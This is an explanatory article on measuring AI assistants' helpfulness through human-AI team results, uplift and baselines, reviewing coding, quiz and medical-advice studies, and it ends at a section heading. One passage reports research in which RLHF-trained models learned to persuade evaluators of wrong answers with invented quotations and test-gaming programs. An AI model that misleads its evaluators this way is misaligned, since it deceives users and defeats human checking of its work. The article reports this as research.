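# Measuring an AI assistant's helpfulness by the performance of the human-AI team

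## What it means to score an assistant by people's results

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that helps a person do tasks such as writing a letter, checking a contract or debugging code. The companies that build assistants and the customers who choose between them mostly judge helpfulness by asking people whether they liked the output, or by counting how many problems the system solves on its own. An evaluator can also compare what people get done with the assistant to what they get done without it. The person and the assistant then form a human-AI team, and the evaluator scores their joint result.

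Suppose the monthly totals in a shop manager's spreadsheet are wrong. She pastes a formula into a chatbot and gets a new one back with a clear explanation. The error message disappears, and she clicks the thumbs-up. Her click is a user rating, which is a person's stated or revealed approval of an output. Scores, votes between two answers and accepted suggestions are also user ratings. The chatbot's maker has tested it on two hundred broken spreadsheets, supplying each one whole, and it repaired 80% of them. That percentage is an AI-alone score. The team result is whether the manager's totals are now correct and how long the work took her.

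These measures need not agree. Perhaps the real fault was that one column held some prices as text, which the new formula skips without warning. The manager never mentioned the column because she did not know it mattered, so the chatbot missed a fault that it would have caught in the maker's test, where it had the whole file. The rating and the solo score are both high, but the totals are wrong. A rival chatbot might ask her two tiresome questions about that column, earn a lower rating and leave her with correct totals. A system that repairs few spreadsheets alone could also help her well, if all she needed was the name of the right function. This invented case shows only that the measures can disagree, and experiments are needed to find out how often they do.

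### Uplift and the two baselines

The manager might have fixed the spreadsheet herself in five minutes, so a correct spreadsheet does not show that the chatbot helped. The evaluator needs a human-alone baseline, which is the result people get on the same tasks without the assistant. Uplift is the change in a person's task result caused by having the assistant.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for studies of this sort, lists conflicting uses of the word "uplift". The research organisation RAND uses it for any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to the question of how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the word for improvement from one version of a model to the next. The paper also criticises "uplift" for implying improvement,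 whereas the neutral statistical term "treatment effect" covers positive, zero and negative results. "Negative uplift" is therefore a slightly awkward phrase, but evaluators need it for results like that of a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

The other baseline is the AI-alone score. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, use the two baselines to distinguish augmentation, where the team does better than the person alone, from synergy, where the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. They illustrate the difference with an earlier study in which people judged items after seeing an AI's prediction, with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for each task.

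| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points |
| Classifying bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points |

The hotel reviews showed the larger uplift, but the team scored four points below the software alone, so the people's involvement lowered the result. The bird task showed less uplift but did produce synergy, so uplift alone is not enough to judge a team's success. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it.

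The relevant baseline depends on the decision. If law, ethics or safety requires a person to do the work, augmentation is enough to justify the assistant. Otherwise, a team without synergy is hard to defend on performance grounds, because the person or the AI, whichever is better, could do the work alone.

Uplift is defined by what the assistant caused, so measuring it requires a study that can isolate the assistant's effect. If some staff in an office use a chatbot and finish their spreadsheets early, the chatbot may have made them faster, or the keen users may already have been better with spreadsheets. A randomised controlled trial separates these explanations by randomly assigning people or tasks to a treatment group, which gets the assistant, or a control group, which does not. With enough people or tasks, skill and motivation are spread about evenly across both groups, leaving the assistant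 as the main systematic difference. Safety researchers already make this kind of comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help with chemical or biological weapons, describes studies in which the treatment group has AI tools and the control group has only basic internet access.

Random assignment sometimes produces uneven groups, so a measured uplift has a margin of error. Researchers usually state it as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For example, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI and found that teams outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual results spread), with an interval from 0.45 to 0.61.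 That interval is well above zero, so chance is a poor explanation of the gain. On average, the teams showed augmentation but not synergy, since they did worse than the better of person and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52.

The synergy figure uses only 171 of the comparisons, because the other experiments didn't measure the AI by itself. A confidence interval accounts only for statistical noise, not for badly chosen tasks or, in this case, errors by the AI agents that found the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked the agents' work on 30 papers at each stage.

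### From human factors to language models

The idea of scoring people and machines together is much older than chatbots. Human-factors researchers, who study how people operate equipment such as aircraft and control rooms, have long treated the operator and the machine as one system. One of their standing concerns is reliance, because an operator who trusts an automatic system too much misses its errors, and one who trusts it too little doesn't use its help. In both cases, the system's own accuracy is a poor guide to how the pair will perform.

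*Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) traces the idea of human-computer collaboration to J. C. R. Licklider in 1960. The word "centaur" for such a pair comes from chess. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, introduced "Centaur Chess", in which a person plays with a computer's help, some years after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Kasparov also noticed that the human partner's role changed as the programs grew stronger. A team's result with one generation of software may therefore not hold for the next.

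*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) applied this approach to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Usually, an outside judge rates the quality of a model's final output. The paper's framework, HALIE, also covers the process of interaction, the user's own view, and preference (whether the user enjoyed it). The researchers recorded 1,015 interactions with four models on five tasks: social conversation, question answering, crosswords, summarising and writing metaphors.

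The question-answering experiment comes closest to a modern uplift study. Lee and colleagues recruited 342 online workers for a multiple-choice quiz. Each worker answered half the questions with help from one model and half without, and the researchers also put the questions to the models directly, so the study had both human-alone and AI-alone baselines. TextDavinci was the best assistant overall. Users who had it got 69% right, against 48% to 54% with the other three models. In some subjects, however, the models that scored better alone were not the better assistants. On nutrition, the small model TextBabbage was the worst of the four alone but tied for best as an assistant. On US foreign policy, Davinci was the best alone and Jumbo the worst, yet people did better with Jumbo than with Davinci. The researchers speculate that users were looking up relevant facts rather than asking for the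 answer outright. They also acknowledge that most results did not show such reversals. With only six questions per subject, the reversals are weak evidence about those particular models, but they are enough to show that an evaluator cannot simply infer the team's result from the AI-alone score.

User ratings didn't match performance in the crosswords, where 350 workers each spent about half an hour on one of five puzzles with one of four models. They rated TextDavinci the most helpful on every puzzle, but its users filled in significantly more correct letters on only one and did worse on another. Lee and colleagues suspect that fluent, confident misinformation explains the mismatch. Every solver had a model to consult, so the study compares assistants but doesn't measure uplift. All four models are long obsolete, but the method still applies, as does the warning that people can be sincerely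 wrong about whether they were helped.

### The case for making team results standard

In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that machine-learning researchers should report team results alongside solo ones whenever they release a model. By convention, researchers treat a problem as solved once the best system, working alone, beats a human score, so developers try to win recognition by building systems that do the job better without a person. They get no credit on these benchmarks for a system that asks a good clarifying question, admits doubt, adapts to a beginner or helps its user learn. The paper argues that solo benchmarks therefore steer development towards replacing people, which is likely to lower wages and increase inequality.

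Experiments give the technical half of the argument some support, suggesting that what developers optimise for matters. Kulveit and colleagues point to 2019 work on the cooperative video game Overcooked, in which agents optimised for playing with people scored far higher in human-AI teams than agents trained only by self-play. They also cite Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that maximising an AI's own accuracy can make the team less useful, because people struggle to predict when a complex model will fail.

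The economic half of the argument has less support. It relies on models in which incentives influence the direction of technical change, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that those models seldom cover leaderboards or benchmark design. Customers' willingness to pay is presumably a strong incentive too. Nobody has measured how much changing a benchmark would affect what companies build.

Scoring the team also does not by itself preserve the person's role in the work. In the hotel-review task, participants could have raised the team's accuracy from 69% to 73% by accepting every verdict the software gave. A developer who optimized only for the team score might build the sort of system that Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

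Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, make a similar case under the name "centaur evaluations", and their version goes some way to meeting the difficulty. A centaur evaluation has three required parts: a human participant, an interface that fixes what the human and the model can see and do, and a scoring rule. The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, borrows a formula from economics to describe the outcome:

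Y = fᵢ(K, L)

Here Y is the team's performance with model *i*, K is the computing budget (measured, for example, in tokens, the chunks of text a model processes) and L is minutes of human time. Setting K to zero gives the human-alone baseline, fᵢ(0, L), and setting L to zero gives the AI-alone score, fᵢ(K, 0). The evaluator can then calculate the uplift from adding the AI to the person and from adding the person to the AI. Reporting both shows whether the person still contributes anything. With the bird photographs, adding the AI raised people's score by 9 points, and adding people raised the AI's score by 17. With the hotel reviews, adding people lowered the AI's score by 4 points.

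The formula also yields a marginal value, ∂fᵢ/∂L, the change in performance for each additional minute of human time. This value is attractive to an employer, but a single trial gives the team's performance at only one combination of K and L, so the evaluator has to repeat the task at several time budgets to estimate the slope.

The obvious objection to measuring helpfulness this way is that it is slow and expensive. A developer can benchmark an assistant on its own overnight, but a study with people needs ethical approval, recruitment, payment and weeks of work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing human-only, AI-only and mixed teams on AI research tasks, but rates the feasibility as only moderate, partly because skilled programmers and machine-learning researchers are expensive participants.

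Kulveit and colleagues reply with three tiers of evaluation. Standalone benchmarks screen for basic capability quickly and cheaply. Surrogate tests replace the human partner, often with a language model that simulates the user, and let developers try out changes at moderate cost. Tests with real participants come last, for systems close to deployment or for setting a first baseline in a new field. *CentaurBench* (2026) has a surrogate variant in which an assistant model writes advice for a weaker "worker" model, which then produces the deliverable. Kulveit and colleagues accept that surrogates probably understate the biases, fatigue and variety of real users, so they would not use them to replace the final tier.

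The tiers seem to address cost reasonably well, but speed less so. They reduce the number of human trials without shortening any of them, and a developer may replace a model before a months-long trial of it ends. Kulveit and colleagues also cite LMArena, a public leaderboard, as proof that crowdsourced human evaluation can work at scale. But LMArena's volunteers vote for the answer they prefer, which is a user rating and takes far less effort than finishing a piece of work. Practice still lags behind the proposals. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists its own centaur evaluations as "currently being prepared".

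Human-computer interaction researchers already have validated measures of trust, mental effort and shared awareness, so a sceptic might say that this is all part of their field and that machine-learning researchers should use its methods. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, but those measures depend on questionnaires, trained observers or participants who think aloud, and none of these scales to a leaderboard with hundreds of remote, often anonymous entries. Researchers would need signals from the interaction logs that can reliably replace the questionnaires, and they do not have them yet. This is a fair reply for measures of how the collaboration went, but it matters less for the team's result, because a script can often check whether a spreadsheet's totals add up, whoever fixed it.

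An AI-alone score is the right measure for systems that will act with no person at hand. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which need thorough testing on their own even though they operate among other drivers, remote operators and regulators. They would keep standalone evaluation but object to researchers treating it as the only evaluation worth doing. An autonomous benchmark measures what a system can do unattended, while a team evaluation measures what people can do with it, so a high autonomous score and a low uplift can both be correct.

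For some purposes, an evaluator wants results for both the AI alone and the human-AI team. Chan and colleagues, for example, want to know how far AI could take over AI research. If AI-only teams did best on their tasks, that would suggest more room for automation. If mixed teams did best, people would still be adding something, but what they add depends on the protocol. If the person mainly checked the AI's work, the result would be evidence that human oversight improves the output. It would not be evidence about oversight if the two worked in parallel without interacting.

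Kulveit and colleagues sketch a first test along these lines, using real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from open-source software projects. The test would compare a programmer alone, the AI alone, the two working together in real time, and the two taking turns, with one picking up where the other left off. The researchers would record how many issues each condition resolved, how long that took, how good the code was, and whether programmers accepted the AI's suggestions when they were right and overrode them when they were wrong. They would also give the programmers a separate set of problems to solve unaided before and after the session, to see whether working with the AI had made them better at working without it.

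## What user ratings and AI-alone scores leave out

HALIE's quiz and crossword tasks gave early examples of an AI's solo score or user rating being a poor guide to the team's performance. Later studies compared these measures with more participants, and some kept transcripts that show where in the interaction the AI's help was lost.

### Coding speed against benchmarks and approval

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared user ratings and AI-alone scores with what programmers got done. They built a website with a code editor and gave 243 people, about 80% of them computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many short Python tasks as they could. One group had no AI. The others had one of seven models, either as autocomplete, which offers a continuation when the programmer pauses, or in a chat window beside the editor. A task counted as complete when the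 code passed a hidden set of tests. The model did not receive the task description unless the programmer typed it in, because in ordinary work only the programmer knows the goal at the start.

The models included Meta's CodeLlama 7b, the larger CodeLlama 34b, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, each in an autocomplete and a chat variant. Their scores rise in that order on HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems that a model solves alone. People without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. The times and helpfulness ratings below combine the two variants of each model.

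| Model | Time per task against no AI | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat messages with code copied | Helpfulness rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

The benchmark correctly ranked the three models by how much time they saved people. But only GPT-3.5's time saving was statistically significant, and no model significantly raised the number of tasks people completed. Mozannar and colleagues suspect that 35 minutes was too short for that.

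The size of the benchmark gaps was a worse guide to users' speed. Among the chat variants, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster. The researchers added GPT-4o after its release, too late to include it in the randomisation. It saved 60 seconds per task and did not differ significantly from GPT-3.5 in chat. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that benchmark gains may stop helping users after a certain point. They may be right, but each condition had only about 30 people, and the confidence interval on the 8.3% runs from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster, which includes a gain as large as the 22.8% between the two CodeLlama models.

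CodeLlama-34b saved people about a minute per task, yet they accepted and copied its output least often and rated it the least helpful. The differences in acceptance and copying between the two CodeLlama models could be chance, so the study doesn't show that people reliably approve less of models that help them more. Still, someone who looked only at acceptance rates would have had no reason to prefer the larger model.

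Participants' comments suggest why. Of those who commented on CodeLlama-34b's autocomplete, 54% complained that it ignored the context, for example by suggesting code in the wrong language. In chat it took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the other two models. Acceptance is also a crude measure of use, since programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted and then delete it. When the researchers checked whether accepted code was still there after 15, 30 and 60 seconds, suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 had lasted more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which agrees with the task completion times. Persistence is almost as easy to log as acceptance and looks like the better signal, although three models are too few to validate it.

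### The same questions with and without a user

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers routinely use to report what a model knows, into conversations between people and a chatbot. Each participant read a question and its four options, said how confident they felt, and then discussed it with the chatbot in their own words before choosing an answer. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Participants had to send at least one message per question, and the interface blocked copying and pasting, because the researchers wanted to imitate someone with a question in mind rather than a text on the screen. Some people answered each question unaided first, while others went directly to the chatbot. Participants were paid $5 plus ten cents for each correct answer.

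The published dataset holds 7,336 conversations, including some from pilots. The results below come from the main study, which recruited 650 online workers. The team columns show results for participants who went directly to the chatbot. For the AI-alone score, the researchers gave the model the full question and answer options and did not restrict the form of its reply.

| Subject | Person alone | GPT-4o alone | Team with GPT-4o | Person alone | Llama alone | Team with Llama |
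|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78% | 99% | 92% | 81% | 88% | 86% |
| High-school maths | 41% | 85% | 70% | 45% | 64% | 62% |
| College maths | 28% | 73% | 52% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| Conceptual physics | 55% | 97% | 84% | 46% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 72% | 79% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

GPT-4o greatly improved people's scores in maths and physics, but people using it still scored 7 to 21 points lower than the model alone. People using Llama scored about the same as Llama alone in maths and much higher on the moral scenarios, where they hardly needed help. Averaged over the subjects, GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone, by 9 when people used them, and by 5 among people who had first tried the question themselves. A company that could run Llama, the smaller model, cheaply on its own devices might reasonably decide not to pay more for a 5-point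 improvement.

The AI-alone score was also a poor guide to which questions people would get right. Across questions, its correlation with team accuracy was about 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match. Chang and colleagues calculated that the correlation would have been about 0.9 if the two accuracies were really the same and differed only because of noise from the small number of people per question. The AI-alone score's correlation with how much people improved was even lower, at about 0.26.

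The people in ChatBench mostly benefited, but *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit in a trial of medical advice. In the trial, 1,298 UK adults read scenarios of everyday illness, such as a persistent headache. They chose the service the patient needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind that choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group.

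Given the full scenario, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. The models alone chose the right service 56.3% of the time, and people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group. Members of the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. The trial therefore shows that the chatbots did not improve on the web, but it has no baseline for people working without any aid.

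A developer would not have learned of this from medical exam questions. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark made from licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Language models playing the patient were no substitute for people either, because their success at naming conditions was unrelated to the real participants' success.

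### What people leave out

Users tell a model what seems worth mentioning, which may be less than a benchmark would provide. In the medical trial, a relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. When given the full scenario, all three models had identified a relevant condition more than 90% of the time. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Several people asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress, which narrowed the range of possible replies.

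Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. Bean and colleagues conclude that a medical chatbot will need a similar interviewing skill. An exam question that already contains every relevant fact cannot test this skill.

ChatBench shows the same loss on school questions. Only 34% of its conversations followed the course a benchmark assumes, in which the user restates the question almost exactly, the model answers, and the user submits that answer. Chang and colleagues examined the conversations in which users got a question wrong even though GPT-4o alone had answered it correctly in all fifty attempts. In 43% of these conversations, GPT-4o never gave a clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. In 69%, the user's first message did not closely restate the question. Typically the user asked a related question and left out a fact needed for the calculation,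 as the shop manager did with her column of prices.

GPT-4o classified the conversations, which may have affected these percentages. The ban on pasting probably also made omissions more common than they would be for someone who could copy the text. The ban is more realistic for a question about one's own symptoms, where there is no text to paste, than for a student's homework.

A user's wording sometimes improves the model's answer. When people working with GPT-4o correctly answered questions that it almost always got wrong alone, the model had supplied the correct answer in 49% of the conversations. An AI-alone score can therefore understate or overstate an assistant's helpfulness, and only a log of the conversations shows which.

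### Good answers that people pass over

Even when a relevant condition came up in the medical conversations, people often left it out of their final answer. With GPT-4o, a relevant condition appeared in 65.7% of conversations but in at most 34.5% of answers. Some of that drop comes from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a longer answer had a better chance. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and participants wrote down 1.33. But the control group was scored the same way and still did better than the participants who used the models.

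Participants also seem to have had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The doctors' list included 34.0% of the conditions that the models suggested and 38.7% of the conditions that participants wrote down. If participants had been good at picking out the right suggestions, the second figure should have been far higher.

Participants had some reason to doubt the models. Two of them described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain) in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. In another conversation, a participant in this British study was advised to call both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line. Bean and colleagues suggest that even occasional errors like these could lead users to disregard sound advice. Some participants had no way to check the content, so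 they judged the advice by how it was delivered. One explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back some details to test the model's suggestions against them later.

Professional training does not obviously solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite two studies in which the AI alone did better than the doctors using it. In one, AI assistance did not improve radiologists' performance at reading chest X-rays. In the other, a language model helped physicians only marginally.

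ChatBench suggests that where human-AI teams fail depends on the form of the task. When people got a question wrong that GPT-4o reliably answered alone, the correct answer had appeared in the conversation in only 36% of cases. Most of these failures therefore began earlier, with how people worded the question. This fits the multiple-choice format, where a user only has to match the chatbot's answer to one of four options. In the medical task, people had to compose the answer themselves from several competing suggestions.

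These two kinds of loss need different fixes. An evaluator who keeps transcripts can separate them by measuring how often the AI is right alone, how often the right answer appears in the conversation, and how often the person's final answer is right. A drop from the first rate to the second suggests that the assistant should ask more questions. If the drop is from the second to the third, the assistant needs to present its conclusions more clearly or more consistently.

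### Bad answers that people accept

In the part of ChatBench where people first answered each question unaided, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers with the chatbot's help but changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. They gained on balance, but user ratings can't reflect the switches from right to wrong if users never learn of the mistake. Training a model to earn high ratings can make such switches more likely.

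Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested that possibility in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's judgements of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then train the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. The researchers trained two small models this way and asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which was which.

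In the reading task, 35 evaluators saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's argument for the answer it chose. They had three minutes to decide whether that answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. In one version of the reading task, the model's training used votes from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. After that training, evaluators' approval of the model's answers rose by 9.4 points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In a matched set, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

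The programming results went the same way. Approval rose by 14.3 points with little change in correctness, and evaluators approved 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. As a stand-in for human judgement, Wen and colleagues had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot had checked programs with two or three simple tests. The model learned to write tangled programs that passed the few tests people wrote but failed many of the others. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier model's and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. On the reading task, evaluators found the trained model's invented quotations and statistics more convincing than the earlier model's, which were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical.

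The researchers also trained models on actual correctness instead of approval. These models became more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, their answers were right more often, but their arguments were weak, so evaluators tended to mark themselves as unsure. Someone choosing between systems on approval alone might well have picked the model that had learned to persuade instead of the more accurate one.

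This experiment measures how well people check an output under time pressure, which is only one part of working with an assistant. Users with more time would presumably catch more errors. The models were also small, with about seven billion parameters each. A rating may track quality reasonably well until a developer starts training on it, so if an old study found that users' votes agreed with correctness, evaluators can't assume they still do.

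The difficulty of predicting when a model will fail also leads people to accept bad answers. Bansal and colleagues study it in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020), for a person who either accepts an AI's recommendation or solves the case herself. They argue that predictable performance may be worth a small loss of accuracy. The arithmetic is simple. If the person accepts the AI's answer on a share *s* of cases, then

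team accuracy = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *h*

where *a* is the AI's accuracy on the cases she accepts and *h* is her own accuracy on the rest. The AI's overall accuracy does not appear in the formula.

Suppose a loan officer gets 90 out of 100 applications right by herself and is equally accurate on every kind of application. One system also gets 90 right, with its errors scattered at random, so she ends up with 90 whether she follows it or ignores it. Another system gets only 86 right, but all 14 of its errors fall among the 40 applications from self-employed people. She can accept its answers on the other 60 and decide the self-employed applications herself, getting 36 right. The team gets 96 right with the less accurate system, and she decides fewer than half of the applications herself.

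That example is invented, and it assumes she knows where the second system fails. Bansal and colleagues trained models on real datasets from high-stakes fields to maximise the expected value of the team's decisions instead of the AI's accuracy. This improved the expected value, but they calculated it from assumptions about the person's skill and how serious a mistake would be. Real users, like those in the medical trial, may not know when to trust a system even if its failures follow a pattern.

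### When the cheaper measures are good enough

User ratings are still useful. Mozannar and colleagues asked programmers about the strain of the work as well as the helpfulness of the AI. On a scale from 1 to 20, frustration averaged 13.5 among people using CodeLlama-34b's autocomplete, 9.6 among people with no AI, and 8.1 among people using GPT-3.5's autocomplete. These averages come from only about 30 people each, so they are limited evidence, but they suggest that users who gave CodeLlama-34b a low rating may have been accurately reporting that it was annoying to work with.

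Annoyance also matters to an employer, because people at work can switch off an assistant that interrupts their train of thought, which reduces its uplift to zero. Participants in a 35-minute paid session put up with it. The programmers also rated chat as significantly more helpful than autocomplete, although they performed similarly with both. They may have misjudged their own productivity, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, or found chat more pleasant. Evaluators can't tell which from a single question about helpfulness, so they do better to ask separately about effort, frustration and perceived speed.

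For some tasks, success is mostly a matter of the user's opinion. If someone wants a warmer tone in a wedding speech and thinks the new draft is worse, no hidden test can prove her wrong. Even then, her rating covers only what she can see. She can judge the tone as she reads, but not whether the speech gives the right date for the couple's first meeting.

AI-alone scores work best for coarse comparisons. In the coding study, the benchmark identified the weakest model, and in ChatBench, the model that was better alone was also better with users on average. This supports using these scores as a first screen, as Kulveit and colleagues propose. They are less useful for judging how much an assistant will help, or whether it will help at all. The medical models, for example, comfortably passed the exam questions but did not help their users.

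A test of the AI alone should also resemble real use. ChatBench tried the common practice of making the model answer with a single letter, and the resulting score differed from the team's by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the model reply freely reduced the gap to 10 points. The difference was large in high-school maths, where GPT-4o scored 49% with single letters and 85% with free replies, while people using it scored 70%. A developer relying on the single-letter score would have underestimated the team.

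A solo score should come closest to the team result when the user can hand over the whole task as written and can recognise a correct answer, for instance by running a reliable set of tests. The two scores can also be close when those conditions don't hold. Teams using Llama scored within two points of the model alone in elementary and high-school maths, but Chang and colleagues attribute this to opposing effects, with users leaving out information but also catching some of the model's frequent mistakes. A better model would make fewer mistakes for users to catch, so the two scores might no longer match.

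All of these findings may not hold for newer models. The medical trial was published in February 2026, but its participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, and the other studies used models that were no newer. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users will benefit. More medical knowledge could hardly have made much difference to how often users named the right condition, because the models alone already did so about 95% of the time. A newer model might help more if it asks about missing symptoms and gives consistent advice, and researchers who repeat the trial could check the transcripts for both.

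## Choosing what the team is compared with

Someone who repeats the medical trial with a newer chatbot has to decide what to compare its users with. Comparing them with people who have no chatbot shows whether the chatbot helps. A comparison with the chatbot alone shows whether the users still add anything, and a comparison with people who use a different chatbot shows which of the two helps more. The same team result can look good in one comparison and bad in another.

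### The three gains

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, write the first two comparisons as average gains. For any task, T is the team's result, Y_H is the result of the person alone, and Y_A is the result of the AI alone. Then

Δ_H = E[T − Y_H]

Δ_A = E[T − Y_A]

where E means the average over the tasks that the team will face in practice. Δ_H is the uplift. For the fake hotel reviews, Δ_H was +14 points and Δ_A was −4.

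Khosravi and Huo would keep a team only if both gains exceed their thresholds:

Δ_H > δ_H and Δ_A > δ_A

Each δ is the smallest improvement that would justify using the team instead of that alternative. If both are zero, the team only has to beat the person alone and the AI alone. A hospital that pays a radiologist to read scans alongside a model might reasonably set δ_A higher, because the model alone would be cheaper. Where the law requires a doctor to decide, only Δ_H matters.

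The gain from using one assistant instead of another is E[T₁ − T₂], where T₁ and T₂ are the results of people using the first and second assistants. The human-alone baseline cancels out, since (T₁ − Y_H) − (T₂ − Y_H) = T₁ − T₂. An evaluator can therefore rank two assistants without a group that works unaided, as long as similar people do the same tasks with both. But people might still do better with no assistant than with the higher-ranked one. The RealHumanEval coding study made that comparison possible by including a group without AI alongside its seven models.

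The evaluator also has to say exactly what "alone" means. The control group in the medical trial could search the web, and ChatBench's AI-alone scores depended on how the model had to answer. For GPT-4o on high-school maths, Δ_A was +21 points against the model's single-letter answers and −15 against its free replies, although the users did the same thing in both comparisons.

### Assisted doctors against both baselines

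Khosravi and Huo reanalysed two published studies, one on chest X-rays and one on melanoma, a skin cancer. For each case, the researchers recorded clinicians' judgements without AI support, their judgements with it, and the model's own prediction. The clinician or model states a probability *p* that the patient has the disease. The score is 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. A dermatologist who gives a 70% chance of melanoma scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if the patient has it and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if not.

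Clinicians judging possible melanomas scored 0.0836 higher with ordinary AI support than without it, but 0.0206 lower than the model alone. The support therefore closed about 80% of the 0.1042 gap between unaided clinicians and the model. A hospital that compared assisted clinicians only with unaided ones would see a clear success but would not learn that the model alone scored higher than the assisted clinicians.

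The shortfall against the model is less certain than the gain over the clinician. Its standard error, a measure of how much chance affects an estimate, is 0.0108, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.042 to just above zero. Because the interval includes zero, the result is not firm evidence that the doctors lowered performance. The team still fails Khosravi and Huo's rule, which requires evidence that the team is better.

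The table shows both gains for each of the six settings, with standard errors in brackets. A read is one clinician judging one case. The X-ray data come from two experimental designs, each with and without the patient's history.

| Setting | Gain over model alone | Gain over clinician alone | Reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays without patient history (design 2) | −0.0175 (0.0055) | +0.0056 (0.0026) | 1,980 |
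| X-rays with patient history (design 2) | −0.0143 (0.0063) | +0.0024 (0.0031) | 1,977 |
| X-rays without patient history (design 3) | −0.0246 (0.0091) | +0.0185 (0.0073) | 875 |
| X-rays with patient history (design 3) | −0.0157 (0.0073) | +0.0106 (0.0076) | 875 |
| Melanoma with ordinary AI support | −0.0206 (0.0108) | +0.0836 (0.0107) | 1,508 |
| Melanoma with AI support and explanations | −0.0328 (0.0108) | +0.0713 (0.0107) | 1,508 |

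Assisted clinicians did not beat both baselines in any of the six settings, which covered 8,723 reads in total. The six settings come from only two studies, so the results are not independent. Some clinicians also saw the same case more than once and may have remembered it. In the two X-ray settings with patient history, even the gain over the unaided clinician could be due to chance.

The score also leaves out time. In the X-ray study, an assisted read took 117 seconds on average, and an unaided one took 176. A hospital short of radiologists might value that saving more than a tiny change in accuracy.

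Coding can give the opposite result. On CentaurEval, a benchmark designed for collaboration, the agent alone passed 0.67% of tasks, people alone 18.89%, and the two together 31.11%.

### Which teams beat both

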